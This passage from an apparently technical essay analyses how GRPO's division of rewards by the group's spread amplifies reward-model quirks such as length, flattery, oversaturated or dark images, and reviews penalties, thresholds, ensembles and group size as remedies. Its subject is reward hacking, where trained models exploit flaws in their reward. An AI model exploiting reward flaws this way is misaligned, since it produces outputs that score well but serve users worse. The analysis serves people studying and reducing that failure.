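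Equal weighting is a poor choice when one of the traits is a quirk. In the length example with a quality spread of 0.20, standardizing quality and length separately would raise length's share of the pressure from 6% to 50%. A breeder's index would give length no value and correct for it. In Wang's household tasks, standardizing the prediction reward separately prevented the collapse but left the success rate at 31.2%, compared with 49.5% without that reward. Li and colleagues found that when the second reward was easier to earn, training with separate standardization collapsed much as it did with simple addition.

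Separate standardization also requires separate measurements, but a reward model returns a single number that does not separate quality from other features. Trainers can easily measure length, but they may not know that their reward model also favors flattery or a certain layout.

### Small score gaps in image generation

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in FLUX.1-dev, an image-generation model. Reward models often give nearly identical scores to images made from the same prompt, and dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges the gaps. When the researchers trained FLUX.1-dev on the reward model HPSv2 with groups of eight, the images became oversaturated at around step 160 while the HPSv2 score kept rising. Training on another reward model, UnifiedReward, made the images unnaturally dark.

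To remedy this, they replace scores with win rates. A judge model compares every pair of images in the group, and an image's reward is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins. The table gives scores on their own test of how well images match the prompts, and on ImageReward, a reward model not used in training.

| Training reward | Match to prompt | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 61.3 | 1.27 |
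| HPSv2 score | 58.8 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.6 | 1.38 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 1.44 |

Training on HPSv2 made the images match their prompts less well but raised their scores on ImageReward and two other automatic measures of image quality. These measures are not fully independent of HPSv2 if they also give higher scores to saturated colours.

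Wang and colleagues attribute their success partly to the larger spread of win rates, but GRPO still divides by that spread. If the judge ranks eight images without ties or contradictions, the standardized advantages always run from −1.53 to +1.53, however similar the images are. When all eight are equally good, the judge's slight preference for dark images can decide the whole ranking. Win rates stop a single extreme score from dominating a group, and converting UnifiedReward's scores to win rates reduced the drift towards dark images. But this conversion raised the prompt-matching score by only 0.7 points. The other 5.1 points came from switching to the pairwise judge, so most of that improvement probably reflects a better reward. All these runs kept the division by the spread, so they cannot be used to determine how much of the harm it caused.

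### Penalties, thresholds and ensembles

A common response to these problems is to penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. This limits how far a quirk can spread, but it restrains improvements in quality just as much. Dividing the rewards by s without changing the penalty is also equivalent to multiplying the penalty by s, so the penalty is weak when s is small. In the length example, it becomes about a fifth as strong when quality varies widely, and a twentieth as strong when it is most needed, because the answers tie on quality and differ only in length. Li and colleagues also cite work in which such a penalty alone fails when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare.

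Thresholds address the quirk more directly, if the trainer can identify and measure it. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics with a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight of this reward had little effect on how many answers exceeded the limit. Giving the reward only for correct answers raised accuracy on AIME competition problems from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO, but more answers exceeded the limit (29.2% instead of 2.1% with GRPO). Under a condition like this, a group in which every answer is wrong gives no learning signal. When every answer is correct, the model still learns to be brief, as the trainer intended.

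For a reward model with unknown quirks, a trainer could set a minimum for the divisor or add a larger constant to it. Adding 0.1 would reduce the push towards length from 100 tokens to 33 in tied groups, but only from 24 to 16 in groups whose quality varies widely. This resembles the shrinkage that breeders use for unreliable herd variances. The constant has to be large compared with the spread the quirk causes.

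Averaging several reward models helps if their quirks differ. With four models whose quirks are independent and equally large, the combined quirk has half the standard deviation of a single one. If quality varies as much as each model's quirk, the quirks' share of the pressure falls from 50% to 20%. In tied groups, dividing by the group's standard deviation restores the quirks' full combined weight, although each quirk gets half the push it would get alone. Averaging does not shrink quirks that all the models share, and Li and colleagues cite evidence that shared errors keep ensembles from eliminating reward hacking. In the image experiments, adding a second reward to HPSv2 raised the match to prompts from 58.8 to 61.8, barely above the untrained model, and some visible flaws remained.

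*STAR-GRPO* (2026) uses disagreement between two assessments of each answer to estimate how reliable the reward is, and shrinks the advantages in groups where the reward seems unreliable. In medical reasoning, this improved the ratings from an independent judge and narrowed the gap between those ratings and the training reward. The method should work best against flaws that affect only one of the two assessments.

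### Group size

Ichihara and colleagues varied the group size when training Sarashina, a Japanese language model, to translate English into readable Japanese.

| Group size | BLEURT, GRPO | Readability, GRPO | BLEURT, separate standardization | Readability, separate standardization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
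| 6 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Larger groups made GRPO favour readability more and accuracy less, while the version with separate standardization hardly changed. This agrees with the prediction that a larger group does not remove a bias. For normally distributed rewards, GRPO's selection differential is also 54% larger in groups of six than in pairs, which would speed up exploitation. But the runs with larger groups may also have used more answers in total, and Ichihara and colleagues don't report a judge's ratings for the different sizes. BLEURT was one of the training rewards, so it is not an independent measure of quality.

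Wang kept the training budget constant and tried groups of 4, 8 and 16 attempts at each household task. All three runs collapsed, reaching a success rate of zero at steps 85, 135 and 80 respectively, so the timing showed no regular relationship to group size. However, the software standardized the rewards of all the steps in a group together, and even a group of four attempts could contain up to about 200 steps. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of standardizing only a handful of rewards.

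The other experiments varied the reward or the normalization at a fixed group size. A direct test would add a known length bonus to a reward model's score and train at several group sizes, with and without the division, using the same total number of answers and updates. Judges who ignore length would rate the answers. If the theory is right, length should grow at nearly the same rate in groups of 8 and 64, and dropping the division should slow the growth most on prompts whose answers are about equally good.
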